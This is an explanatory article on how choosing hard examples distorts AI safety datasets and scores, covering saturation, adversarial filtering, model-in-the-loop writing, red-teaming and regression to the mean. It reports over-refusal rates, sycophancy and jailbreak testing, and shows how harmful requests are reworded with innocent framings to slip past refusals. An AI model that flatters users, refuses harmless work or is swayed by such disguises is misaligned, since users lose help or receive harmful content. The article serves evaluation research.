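# Selection artifacts from choosing hard examples for AI safety datasets

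## Safety datasets and the reasons for selecting hard examples

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts that developers and researchers use to test how an AI system responds to requests that are dangerous or only look dangerous. Each prompt has a label, usually "harmful" or "harmless", which determines what counts as a good response. An evaluator sends the prompts to a model, judges the responses and reports the share that were good or bad. People who build these datasets often keep only the prompts that current models handle badly, because the models pass nearly all the others. The prompts they keep are the hard set, and the full collection they chose from is the candidate pool.

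Choosing hard prompts makes a test more useful for some purposes, but it also changes what the score means and can leave unintended patterns in the data. A selection artifact is a pattern in a dataset, or a shift in a score, that comes from the choice of examples rather than the behaviour being measured.

### What safety datasets measure

The most familiar kind of safety dataset tests whether a model declines harmful requests. A mild example is "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her finding out?" A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts on which the response did not help with the harm. A flat refusal and a suggestion to talk to the flatmate would both count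 as harmless. Researchers who study attacks on models usually report the opposite figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that get a harmful answer. An adversarial request is one that someone has worded or disguised to get past the model's safety training.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on such a test, so developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The useful prompts for this are harmless but sound harmful, such as "What kills the weeds in a gravel drive fastest?" Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless prompts when tested through the programming interface (API) with no added instructions. It refused 0.34% of them on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where a standing set of instructions accompanies every conversation.

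Other datasets test a classifier, a separate system that flags or blocks text it classifies as harmful. One item might pair the message "Lend me twenty pounds or I'll show everyone that photo" with the label "harmful". A classifier can err by missing a threat or by flagging an innocent message. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the safeguards around Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms, so measuring the classifier's accuracy requires labelled messages. Developers also tend to test the model with these safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did for the Fable 5.1 figures, so users of the finished product would not meet every failure found in such a test.

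The failure rate is the share of prompts on which a system gives the wrong kind of response, whether unsafe help or a needless refusal. A grader decides which responses count as wrong, and it can be a person, a classifier or, increasingly, another language model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes language-model graders that check whether a response breaks the company's policies. Such pass-or-fail verdicts do not measure severity. The faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than its predecessor on one category of sexual content, but when OpenAI's researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy violations were of low severity.

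### When a test stops telling models apart

A test is saturated when current models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 includes a test that is approaching saturation. On single harmful requests in English, Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time (±0.29 points), against 97.27% (±0.43) for Opus 4. The newer model therefore failed less than half as often (1.24% against 2.73%), and the margins are narrow enough to show that the improvement was real. The same document gives over-refusal rates of 0.08% (±0.09) for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% (±0.07) for Opus 4. Each of these margins is larger than the rate itself, so the comparison shows only that both models rarely refuse these prompts.

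By September 2026 the harmful-request test was also saturated on claude.ai, where Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Fable 5 scored 99.54%. Through the API, without the site's instructions, they scored 94.67% and 96.94% respectively. So a test that is saturated for models run one way can still be quite informative about the same models run another way.

OpenAI had reached this point earlier with its standard set of forbidden requests. In the GPT-5 system card, it called that set relatively saturated, attributed some of the small differences between models to noise, and said it would soon publish results only from a harder set, the Production Benchmarks.

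Why not just use more prompts? Some arithmetic shows how quickly that becomes impractical. Suppose two models have true failure rates p₁ and p₂, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts each model must answer:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

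The bracketed term measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the constant 7.85 comes from the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the models, so a gap one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many prompts if the chance variation stays the same. The table below applies the formula to Anthropic's published rates, treated as exact, and to an imagined hard set.

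| Comparison | Failure rates | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 2.73% and 1.24% | about 1,400 |
| Harmless requests: Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 0.08% and 0.05% | about 113,000 |
| Harmful requests on claude.ai: Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | 0.47% and 0.46% | about 7.3 million |
| Imagined hard set: older and newer model | 50% and 25% | about 55 |

The difference in the third row may well not exist, and few people would spend the money to find out. More commonly, a developer hopes that a new model has halved the failure rate. When failures are rare, the formula reduces to roughly 47 divided by the old rate, which means about 2,350 prompts at an old rate of 2% and 23,500 at 0.2%. In either case, the older model has to fail about 47 times before the evaluator has enough data to judge whether the rate has halved.

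Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, so they can save some effort by looking only at the prompts where the two disagree. Even in the best case, where the old model also fails on every prompt that the new model fails on, they still need about 800 prompts to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

### The case for hard sets

A hard set avoids this problem because models fail on it more often. In the table's last row, the newer model again fails half as often as the older one, and 55 prompts are enough to show the difference. A hard set is more sensitive as long as the improvement also appears on the hard prompts, where a developer would most like to see it.

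Cost is another reason to select hard examples. Evaluators pay to generate and grade every response, so on a test that models pass 99% of the time, they pay for 99 passes to see one failure. Long conversations cost far more than single questions. The influence-operations test that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. A test of 160 conversations is too small to detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point, so it should include situations that some models get wrong.

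Human testers cost even more. Trajectory Labs, a contractor that tried to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on software, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests to produce 11 candidate breaks, and the model did not build a complete attack unaided in any of them. After that much work, it makes sense to keep the 11 separate from the thousands of requests that led nowhere. A specialist can also read a short list of difficult cases in full and check each label.

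Hard sets are best suited to finding faults to fix. A pass rate of 99.5% gives an engineer little to work on, whereas a few hundred failures can be read and sorted. When Anthropic's staff investigated why Fable 5.1 scored lower than the previous release through the API, they found that most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still flagged them. Whether this behaviour is a fault is debatable, but staff could only consider the question because they had the failures to read.

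When programmers fix a bug, they have long added the input that caused it to a permanent list of checks. The list doesn't need to represent ordinary use of the program, because its purpose is to stop old bugs from returning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an equivalent practice for language models, in which the company tests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) found in earlier testing.

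A random sample of real conversations would be a poor way to find safety failures, because most of it would be homework, emails and code, with few dangerous requests. Suppose a model fails on one request in 100,000. A random sample of 5,000 requests would have about a 95% chance of missing the failure, yet a service that handled ten million requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily. It therefore makes sense to search for such failures deliberately, and the ones found this way are still real.

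### Selection artifacts and annotation artifacts

Selecting hard examples causes problems when people interpret the results as if the examples had not been selected. For example, if a model fails on 200 of 10,000 prompts, its failure rate is 2%. If a curator keeps only those 200 failures, the model's failure rate on the recorded responses is 100%. The model is no less safe than before, so the entire increase is a selection artifact.

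Published results contain milder versions of this problem. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra did. OpenAI said their lower rates were expected, given the purpose of the prompts, and do not represent performance on real traffic. Some of the gap could exist because the prompts were written to jailbreak the earlier models, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much. Astra may well still be the more robust model, and OpenAI reports other evidence that it is.

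Selecting hard examples can also make a word predict the label when it didn't before. For example, the word "steal" might appear equally often in the harmful and harmless prompts of a pool, so it carries no information about the label. A crude model that refuses every prompt containing "steal" and answers the rest will be wrong on the harmless prompts that contain the word and the harmful prompts that lack it. A hard set built from those mistakes has "steal" in every harmless prompt and in no harmful one. The word now reveals the label, in the opposite direction from the one most people would guess, even though every label is correct and every writer was careful.

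An annotation artifact is a pattern in how people or models wrote a dataset's examples that lets a system guess the label without doing the task. Researchers first measured such patterns in language-inference datasets, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In a safety dataset, the writers of harmful prompts might often open with "Give me step-by-step instructions", while the writers of harmless ones ask ordinary questions. A classifier that read only the first few words would then score well without learning to recognize harm.

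An artifact comes from the writing if the telltale phrase already predicts the label in the candidate pool, and from the selection if the phrase predicts the label only after filtering. Curators cannot check this if they have discarded the pool. When people write new prompts and keep the ones that defeat a particular model, writing and selection happen together, and it may be impossible to tell which of them produced a given pattern.

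Some imbalances in a hard set reflect real weaknesses in the models rather than artifacts. For example, questions about drugs may be overrepresented because models handle them worse than other questions. But a batch of wrong labels on drug questions, or a grader that is too strict about them, would produce the same imbalance.

### Three questions for a score

How much selection artifacts matter depends on how the score will be used. A developer who wants to know where a model fails needs the failures to be real, with correct labels and fair verdicts, but the proportions of different kinds of examples in the set hardly matter.

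A buyer or regulator may want to know which of two models is safer. A test set with an unrepresentative level of difficulty can still be used to compare them, provided the choice of prompts did not favour either model and the set contains the kinds of failure the buyer or regulator cares about. A set made from one model's mistakes may not meet the first condition.

The remaining question, how often failures occur in use, is the most demanding for a dataset because the answer depends on how common each kind of request is among real users. A hard set omits that information by design. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI offers earlier models' scores on its challenging prompts as a guide to relative performance, but warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

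For the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that could provoke it. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model, a drop of about 64%. Early measurements on a random sample of real responses showed the prevalence of sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The fixed set therefore gave a roughly accurate estimate of the improvement, but it could not measure how common sycophancy was in real conversations before or after the change. GPT-4o's score of 0.145, for example, does not mean that it flattered users in 14.5% of conversations.

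## Ways of finding hard examples

The simplest way to build a hard set is to send every candidate prompt to one or more models and keep the prompts that get a bad response. The over-refusal set OR-Bench-Hard-1K, for example, consists of harmless prompts that several large models refused. A filter model is any model whose failures determine which examples stay in the set.

This method needs only a pool, a grader and one response per prompt from each filter model. But when failures are rare, most of the effort goes into prompts that the curator discards, and a model may have failed some of the prompts kept only by chance. Researchers have developed several alternatives, many of them outside safety research, and each changes the data differently.

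### Filtering out predictable examples

In adversarial filtering, a curator takes an existing pool of examples and removes the ones a model gets right. The best-documented version is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a large set of puzzles modelled on an older test of common sense. In one of the older puzzles, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the model has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Each puzzle has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Here, changing "large" to "small" makes the suitcase the right answer.

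Paid workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and 53,000 of them passed a check by three other workers. The researchers then filtered these as follows:

1. Use 6,000 of the questions to train an existing language model, RoBERTa, on the task. Discard those 6,000 afterwards.
2. Run the remaining 47,000 questions through the trained model and store its internal representation of each one, which is a long list of numbers.
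3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the stored numbers. Use it to predict the answers to all the other questions. Do this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Give each question a predictability score: the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions, counting only classifiers that did not train on that question.
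5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the questions that remain. Stop when fewer than 500 reach the threshold or fewer than 10,000 questions are left.

A linear classifier does little more than add up weighted features, so if dozens of them get a question right without having trained on it, the question probably shares a pattern with the others that reveals the answer. The researchers found, for instance, that many puzzles paired a pleasant adjective with the thing a character liked, so the tone of the words was enough to find the answer.

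In the first round, each question gets about 50 predictions and becomes eligible for removal if at least 38 are correct. The filtered set had 12,282 questions, so the procedure must have run for about 70 rounds and trained some 4,500 classifiers. The classifiers take little compute to train, and the large model processes each question only once. The bigger drawback is that the procedure removes three-quarters of the pool. The scores also become less reliable towards the end. Each classifier still trains on 10,000 questions, which leaves so few for testing that a question gets only about 12 predictions by the last round.

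Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, expressed the aim mathematically. Let D be the pool, Φ the stored features and M a family of classifiers. For any subset S of the pool, let R(Φ, S, M) be the expected accuracy of a classifier from M that trains on part of S and makes predictions for the rest. The ideal filtered set is then

the subset S of D, with at least n examples, that minimises R(Φ, S, M).

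A large pool has too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates the answer. When all random splits are equally likely, R is the average of the predictability scores, so removing the examples with the highest scores should reduce it. Each removal changes the scores of the remaining examples, so AFLite trains new classifiers in every round.

Le Bras and colleagues tried this on SNLI, a language-inference dataset with 550,000 training examples. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original to 62.6% on the filtered version. The filtered version had 92,000 training examples, but RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of that size, so most of the drop came from the choice of examples. Repeating the rounds also mattered, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% when the researchers used a single model to remove the most predictable examples in one pass.

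Human accuracy also fell after AFLite filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%. If AFLite had removed only examples with misleading cues, people should have done about as well as before. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also discard examples that are genuinely easy. The stored numbers come from a capable language model, so they can encode correct information about the sentence as well as superficial cues. A linear classifier can succeed by using either, and the predictability score is the same in both cases.

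In a safety dataset, AFLite would tend to remove the most blatant requests, such as "Tell me how to poison next door's dog", because they are easy to classify as harmful. Yet any acceptable model has to refuse these requests, and a test without them would not detect a model that had stopped doing so. AFLite also needs at least two labels to predict, so it can filter a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts but not a set where every prompt is harmful. And because it selects prompts by how predictable their labels are, it may keep some that every chatbot handles well.

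Wrong labels may also accumulate in the filtered set, because a classifier that predicts the true answer for a mislabeled example counts as mistaken, so the example stays. But this doesn't always happen. In a test on artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues reversed some labels, and AFLite removed most of the affected examples.

Filtering can also remove one question from a pair and leave the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions in the filtered WinoGrande set had lost their partners, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. When both questions are present, the words they share cannot indicate the answer. The same applies to a safety dataset that pairs "How much paracetamol is safe for a toddler?" with "How much paracetamol would harm a toddler?" If the filter removes the harmless question, "paracetamol"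 becomes evidence of harm.

How hard the filtered dataset is also depends on which model supplied the features used for filtering. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on a version of SNLI filtered with an older model's features, against 62.6% on the version filtered with its own. The older features left in many examples that were easy for RoBERTa. WinoGrande also soon became easier for newer models. The best model in the original paper scored 79.1%, and by 2022 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%, close to the human score of 94%.

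### SWAG, BERT and HellaSwag

AFLite simplified an earlier, more computationally intensive kind of adversarial filtering, which filters a pool of possible wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used this method to build a test of common sense from video captions. The model reads one caption and the start of the next, then picks the most plausible of four endings. For example, a woman who has just sat down at a piano on stage probably puts her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually came from the real next caption, and a small language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question.

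The filtering reduced the generated endings for each question to nine. In each round, the researchers trained a group of classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested them on the other 20%. When the classifiers rated a generated ending as less likely to be real than the true one, the program could swap it for a candidate they rated more likely to be real, replacing up to two endings per question. The classifiers used only features of style, such as length, common words and how predictable the text was. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

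Workers then compared the real ending with five of the surviving generated ones and removed generated endings that were gibberish or seemed better than the real one. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions and cost $23,000. People answered 88% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered 59.2% correctly.

A model given only the four endings, without the captions, scored about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This kind of test, which gives a simple model only part of the input, is called a partial-input baseline. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because their filter had targeted only style.

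Two months later, *BERT* (2018) introduced a language model that beat the best SWAG result by 27.1 percentage points, which put it just below the human score. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then investigated how BERT had done so well. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG's validation questions, and still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings. Shuffling the words within each ending instead lowered its score by less than ten points. With both changes, BERT scored 60.4%, which was higher than the SWAG paper's best model had scored on intact questions.

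The researchers traced the problem to the language model that had written the wrong endings. When they reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from the SWAG generator never fell below about 75%, however many endings they swapped. On endings from OpenAI's original GPT, its accuracy dropped below 30%. So the cue was an annotation artifact, and filtering could not remove it because the pool contained too few convincing wrong endings.

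Suppose a curator builds a safety dataset from harmful prompts written by real users and harmless prompts generated by a language model. Even after filtering with a weak classifier, the harmless prompts may retain enough of the model's style for a stronger classifier to separate the two groups by style alone.

For their replacement dataset, HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. They also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video captions, but people scored only 60% because many of the remaining "wrong" endings were plausible. Workers then marked realistic wrong endings for replacement over several more rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. Without those checks, many of the answers counted as failures would have been reasonable.

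On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%. BERT was still the best model tested, even though it had been used to filter the questions. The best model from the SWAG paper fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on this set.

Later audits found many faults in HellaSwag. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, had workers check 300 random questions. They found errors in 107 (36%), where either another ending was at least as good as the official answer or a reader could rule out a wrong ending without seeing the context. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 validation questions. The model marked 85.1% as having implausible wrong endings and 8.0% as having more than one correct answer. It also found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of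 68.6% of questions and in the right endings of 24.1%.

The gap between 36% and 85.1% probably reflects differences in the instructions and the judges as much as anything in the data. Chizhov and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on judges, in which they removed the question text and checked whether models changed their answers. On average, about 68% of predictions stayed the same. That figure includes wrong answers, so it is not the share of questions that models can solve from the endings alone. But all ten models in one comparison answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the text, which would almost never happen if they were guessing. The filter had chosen endings that BERT could not recognise as fake in 2019, and models in 2025 could easily rule out many of them.

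### Writing examples until a model fails

A curator without a suitable pool of examples can use model-in-the-loop writing, in which people or models write new examples until a given filter model fails on them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a language-inference dataset over three rounds, each with a stronger filter model.

A worker received a short passage and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The worker then tried to write a statement that fit the label but fooled the model. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other workers checked every statement that the model got wrong, and a third settled disagreements. In one example, the passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand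 fighting, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons were good for both hand-to-hand and ranged fighting, and the model wrongly labeled the statement "definitely correct".

In the first round, the filter model was BERT, trained on existing inference data. For the second round, the researchers trained several versions of RoBERTa on more data, including the first round's examples, and picked one at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit one model's quirks. The third round used a group of models with further training and added passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to articles.

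| Round | Filter model | Average attempts | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures | Share of failures not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | RoBERTa group | 6.4 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | RoBERTa group with more training | 6.4 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

The last column is 100% minus the ratio of the confirmed rate to the apparent rate. It shows why checking becomes more important as models improve. Between the first and second rounds, confirmed failures fell from 18.3% to 8.1% of everything written, while unconfirmed failures fell only from 11.4% to 8.5%, so they made up a larger share of the writers' apparent successes. Some unconfirmed examples may have been valid ones that the checkers misjudged, but a curator who skipped the check would have kept many statements with doubtful labels.

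Confirmed failures are also slow to collect. In the second round, each one took nearly six minutes on average, so a test set of 1,000 would need about 100 hours of work. Nie and colleagues put only confirmed failures in their development and test sets. They used the other examples for training, including those the model had got right.

The first round's test set contains only BERT's failures, so that version of BERT scores exactly 0% on it. The same selection artifact lowered the RoBERTa groups' scores to about 19% and 20% on the sets made from their own failures, well below the 33% expected from random guessing.

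Writers also reuse tricks that work. An expert examined 500 examples from each round and found that 38% of those from the first round and 32% from the second involved numbers, often dates or ages. The share was much lower in the third round, when the passages were more varied and the model had trained on the earlier examples. A dataset written this way therefore overrepresents whatever weakness the writers found first. To test whether models were learning individual writing styles, Nie and colleagues used some writers' examples only for testing. Models did only slightly worse on these examples.

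Safety researchers have also collected hard examples by asking crowd workers to make a model fail. In an early project, workers submitted about 16,000 messages designed to make a classifier mislabel offensive language. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) extended this to whole conversations with chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, and published the method the following year as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. Workers chatted with a bot for 14 turns, keeping the conversation natural while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. They marked each reply from the bot as safe or unsafe and estimated what share of the population would find an unsafe reply objectionable. Three other people checked the labels.

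The resulting dataset has 5,784 conversations. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Since people and bots took turns, roughly a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive. Unlike the Adversarial NLI test sets, the dataset also keeps the safe replies, so a classifier can learn from both safe and offensive ones.

More than 42% of the conversations in this dataset contain at least three unsafe messages or inappropriate probing questions from the worker, whereas earlier research cited by Xu and colleagues suggests that perhaps one in ten ordinary chatbot conversations includes any unprovoked abuse. A bot's failure rate on this dataset therefore measures its behaviour under sustained provocation.

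Reusing such conversations can also put a new bot in a situation it might never have created. In the fixed test that Xu and colleagues released, a new bot continues 180 recorded conversations, and people judge only its last reply. The worker's earlier messages were responses to a different bot, which may have already joined in with an insult. Asking workers to start again with every new bot would avoid this problem, but it would cost more, and each bot would face different messages.

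### Collecting failures from real use

A company with a deployed product can find hard examples in its users' conversations. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks, the harder successor to its saturated set of forbidden requests. It built them around cases that earlier models had handled badly.

Real conversations contain things that a paid writer might never think of, such as a dangerous question halfway through a long discussion of something else. A curator who uses them does not have to invent plausible users or guess which situations occur, but finding the failures is harder. A large service handles too many conversations for anyone to read, so the curator has to rely on complaints, automatic monitors or searches for particular topics, each of which will miss some failures.

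Suppose blatant and subtle failures are equally common, and an automatic monitor catches 90% of the blatant ones but only 30% of the subtle ones. Three-quarters of the failures it finds will be blatant. A hard set made from those failures would make subtle failures look rarer than they are, and a developer who used it to set priorities might neglect them. Adding conversations from user complaints would help only if users noticed the failures that the monitor missed, and someone who wanted dangerous instructions and received them is unlikely to complain.

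Old conversations also contain the earlier model's replies, as in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test. A curator can cut the conversation before the old model's first mistake, but by then a long conversation may have gone in a direction that the new model would have avoided. To protect privacy, the company may also have to remove names and personal details or write a new prompt that preserves the problem, and outside researchers will rarely be able to inspect the originals.

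If a company keeps adding recent failures to its benchmark, the benchmark will stay hard, but scores will no longer be comparable over time. A new model might score lower than its predecessor because it is less safe or because the company has replaced easy cases with harder ones. Running both models on the same version of the benchmark helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Rewriting prompts to make them harder

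Another option is to reword ordinary prompts. Anthropic did this for the "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

A harmful request can be made harder to recognise by adding an innocent explanation. The previous section's example, "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her finding out?", might become "I'm writing a guide to shared tablets. How would someone set one up so that a flatmate's messages appeared on it without her getting an alert?" The purpose is much the same, but the model has to recognise it despite the explanation. A harmless prompt can become harder by sounding more alarming. For example, "What kills the weeds in a gravel drive fastest?" might become "I want everything growing in my drive dead by Sunday. What's the most brutal thing I can buy?"

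No model's failures affect the selection if the curator keeps every rewritten prompt. The original prompts are also available for comparison. If a model handles 98 of 100 original prompts well but only 80 of the rewrites, it evidently has trouble with the new wording, provided the labels are still right. A curator who keeps only the rewrites that a particular model fails on is selecting by that model's failures, as in model-in-the-loop writing.

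The main risk is that the old label may no longer fit the rewritten prompt. Someone really might be writing a guide to shared tablets, and the weed question could now justify a warning about dangerous chemicals. Each change that makes a prompt harder for a model can also make the right response less clear to people, so someone has to judge the new version without relying on the old label. The rewriter's habits can also create a false pattern. If every disguised harmful request mentions a guide, a novel or a university course, a model can learn to treat those words as suspicious. Models that refuse genuine students and novelists will then score better on the set.

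A language model can rewrite prompts quickly, and the curator can control how many prompts cover each topic. But the resulting dataset contains only the forms of difficulty the rewriter thought of. It may include hundreds of fictional framings but no long, confused conversations of the kind that cause trouble in real use.

### Keeping prompts that models handle well

Some curators instead select examples that models already handle safely. StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, keeps harmful requests that models refuse by default. This lets testers tell whether a jailbreak had any effect.

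Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak. If a researcher adds a useless phrase to all 100 and again gets 20 harmful answers, the attack success rate is 20%, although the phrase made no difference. If the researcher first removes the 20 requests that the model already answers, the same phrase should score close to zero. A substantial success rate on the remaining 80 requests is therefore much better evidence that a jailbreak works.

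If a curator keeps only the requests that models refuse without a jailbreak, the set doesn't measure how often those models fail without one, because the requests they failed on have been removed. This rule also favours requests whose harm is obvious, because models refuse those most reliably. A jailbreak that succeeds on them may well work on subtler requests too, but the benchmark doesn't test this. A later model may answer some of the requests without a jailbreak, so researchers should run the plain versions again for each new model.

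RefusalBench applies similar reasoning to a different kind of refusal, which is declining to answer when the given text does not support an answer. It starts from questions that all its models answer correctly, then changes the text to make some of the questions unanswerable. For example, a passage might say that a bridge opened in 1932, and an altered version might give two conflicting dates. A model that still replies "1932" has missed the conflict. Because the model answered the original question correctly, the researcher can largely rule out that it could not read the passage.

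Keeping only the questions that every model answers correctly makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also limits the test to fairly easy questions. The weakest model has the most influence on the selection because it rules out the most questions. If five models each answered 90% of a pool correctly and their mistakes were independent, only 59% of the questions would remain. A stronger model might behave differently on the other 41%, where it would have to work out both the answer and whether the text supported it.

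The table sets out the selection rule and the most likely distortion for each method.

| Method | What the curator keeps | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a pool (OR-Bench-Hard-1K) | Prompts on which the filter models fail | Chance failures, wrong labels and unusually low scores for the filter models |
| AFLite (WinoGrande) | Examples whose labels simple classifiers cannot reliably predict | Loss of blatant cases, broken pairs and difficulty that depends on the model supplying the features |
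| Filtering wrong answers (SWAG, HellaSwag) | Generated answers that classifiers mistake for real ones | Traces of the generator's style, and "wrong" answers that are actually right |
| Model-in-the-loop writing (Adversarial NLI, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | New examples that people write to make a model fail | Repeated tricks, disputed labels and users who are more hostile than usual |
| Failures from real use (Production Benchmarks) | Cases that earlier models handled badly | Too many failures of the kinds that are easy to detect |
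| Rewriting (Anthropic's higher-difficulty evaluations) | Harder versions of ordinary prompts | Changed labels and the rewriter's favourite disguises |
| Keeping refused requests (StrongREJECT) | Harmful requests that models refuse by default | No measure of failures without a jailbreak, and too many obvious requests |
| Keeping answered questions (RefusalBench) | Questions that every model answers correctly | Too many easy questions, with the weakest model having the most influence |

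## Separating difficult prompts from chance failures

BERT scores 0% on the Adversarial NLI test set made from its own mistakes because it always gives the same answer to the same text. Most chatbots can vary their answers because they build a response from small pieces of text, usually drawing each piece at random with better odds for the likelier ones. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal once and a full answer the next time. When a curator sends each prompt once and keeps the failures, the hard set will include some prompts that the model nearly always handles well.

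If the curator runs the same model on the set again, the model will get many of those prompts right, and its failure rate will drop even though the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean. When people select things for an extreme measurement, the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of two blood pressure readings taken minutes apart, which rarely match and are likely to differ more when the first is more extreme.

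The effect is easy to mistake for progress. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes companies that enrol patients in a heart programme because of a heart attack or similar event in the previous year. Those patients' costs would have fallen the next year anyway, so a before-and-after comparison overstates what the programme achieved.

### How far the failure rate falls

Suppose a model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ each time, and that one run has no influence on the next. It then fails k times in a row with probability pᵢ^k. Averaged over the whole pool, the share of prompts that fail k times in a row is E[p^k], where E stands for the average over all prompts. The share that fail k times and then fail again is E[p^(k+1)]. Dividing the second by the first gives the failure rate that the unchanged model should have on a fresh run of the prompts kept:

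expected fresh failure rate = E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k]

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use E[p^k] in the same way to describe how consistently a prompt produces a harmful answer. They warn that accepting prompts after a single success lets in some that succeeded by chance.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on 9,000 prompts in a pool of 10,000, 10% of the time on another 900, and 60% of the time on the last 100. One run produces about 240 failures: 90 from the first group, 90 from the second and 60 from the third. The pool's failure rate is 2.4%.

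The curator keeps those 240 prompts, on which the recorded failure rate is 100%. On a fresh run, the same model should fail on 1% of the first 90, 10% of the next 90 and 60% of the last 60. That makes 0.9 + 9 + 36 = 45.9 failures, or 19.1%. A stricter curator could require several failures in a row:

| Failures in a row | Prompts kept | Of these, from the 60% group | Failure rate on a fresh run |
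|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 60 | 19.1% |
| 2 | 46 | 36 | 49.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 22 | 58.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 59.9% |

The failure rate levels off just below 60% because no prompt in this pool fails more often than that. Even a perfectly chosen hard set would therefore drop from a 100% failure rate to 60% on a fresh run.

About 97.8% of the verdicts in the first run match what the model usually does with that prompt. Yet 180 of the 240 kept prompts are ones the model usually handles well. Verdicts that don't match are rare in the full pool, but keeping only failures puts most of them in the kept set.

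For a single selection run, the formula can also be written as the pool's average failure rate plus the variance of p divided by that average. If every prompt failed 2.4% of the time, the variance would be zero, and the hard set's failure rate on a second run would be 2.4%, the same as a random sample's. If 240 prompts always failed and the rest never did, that rate would be 100%. A second run therefore shows how much of the apparent difficulty comes from the prompts and how much was luck.

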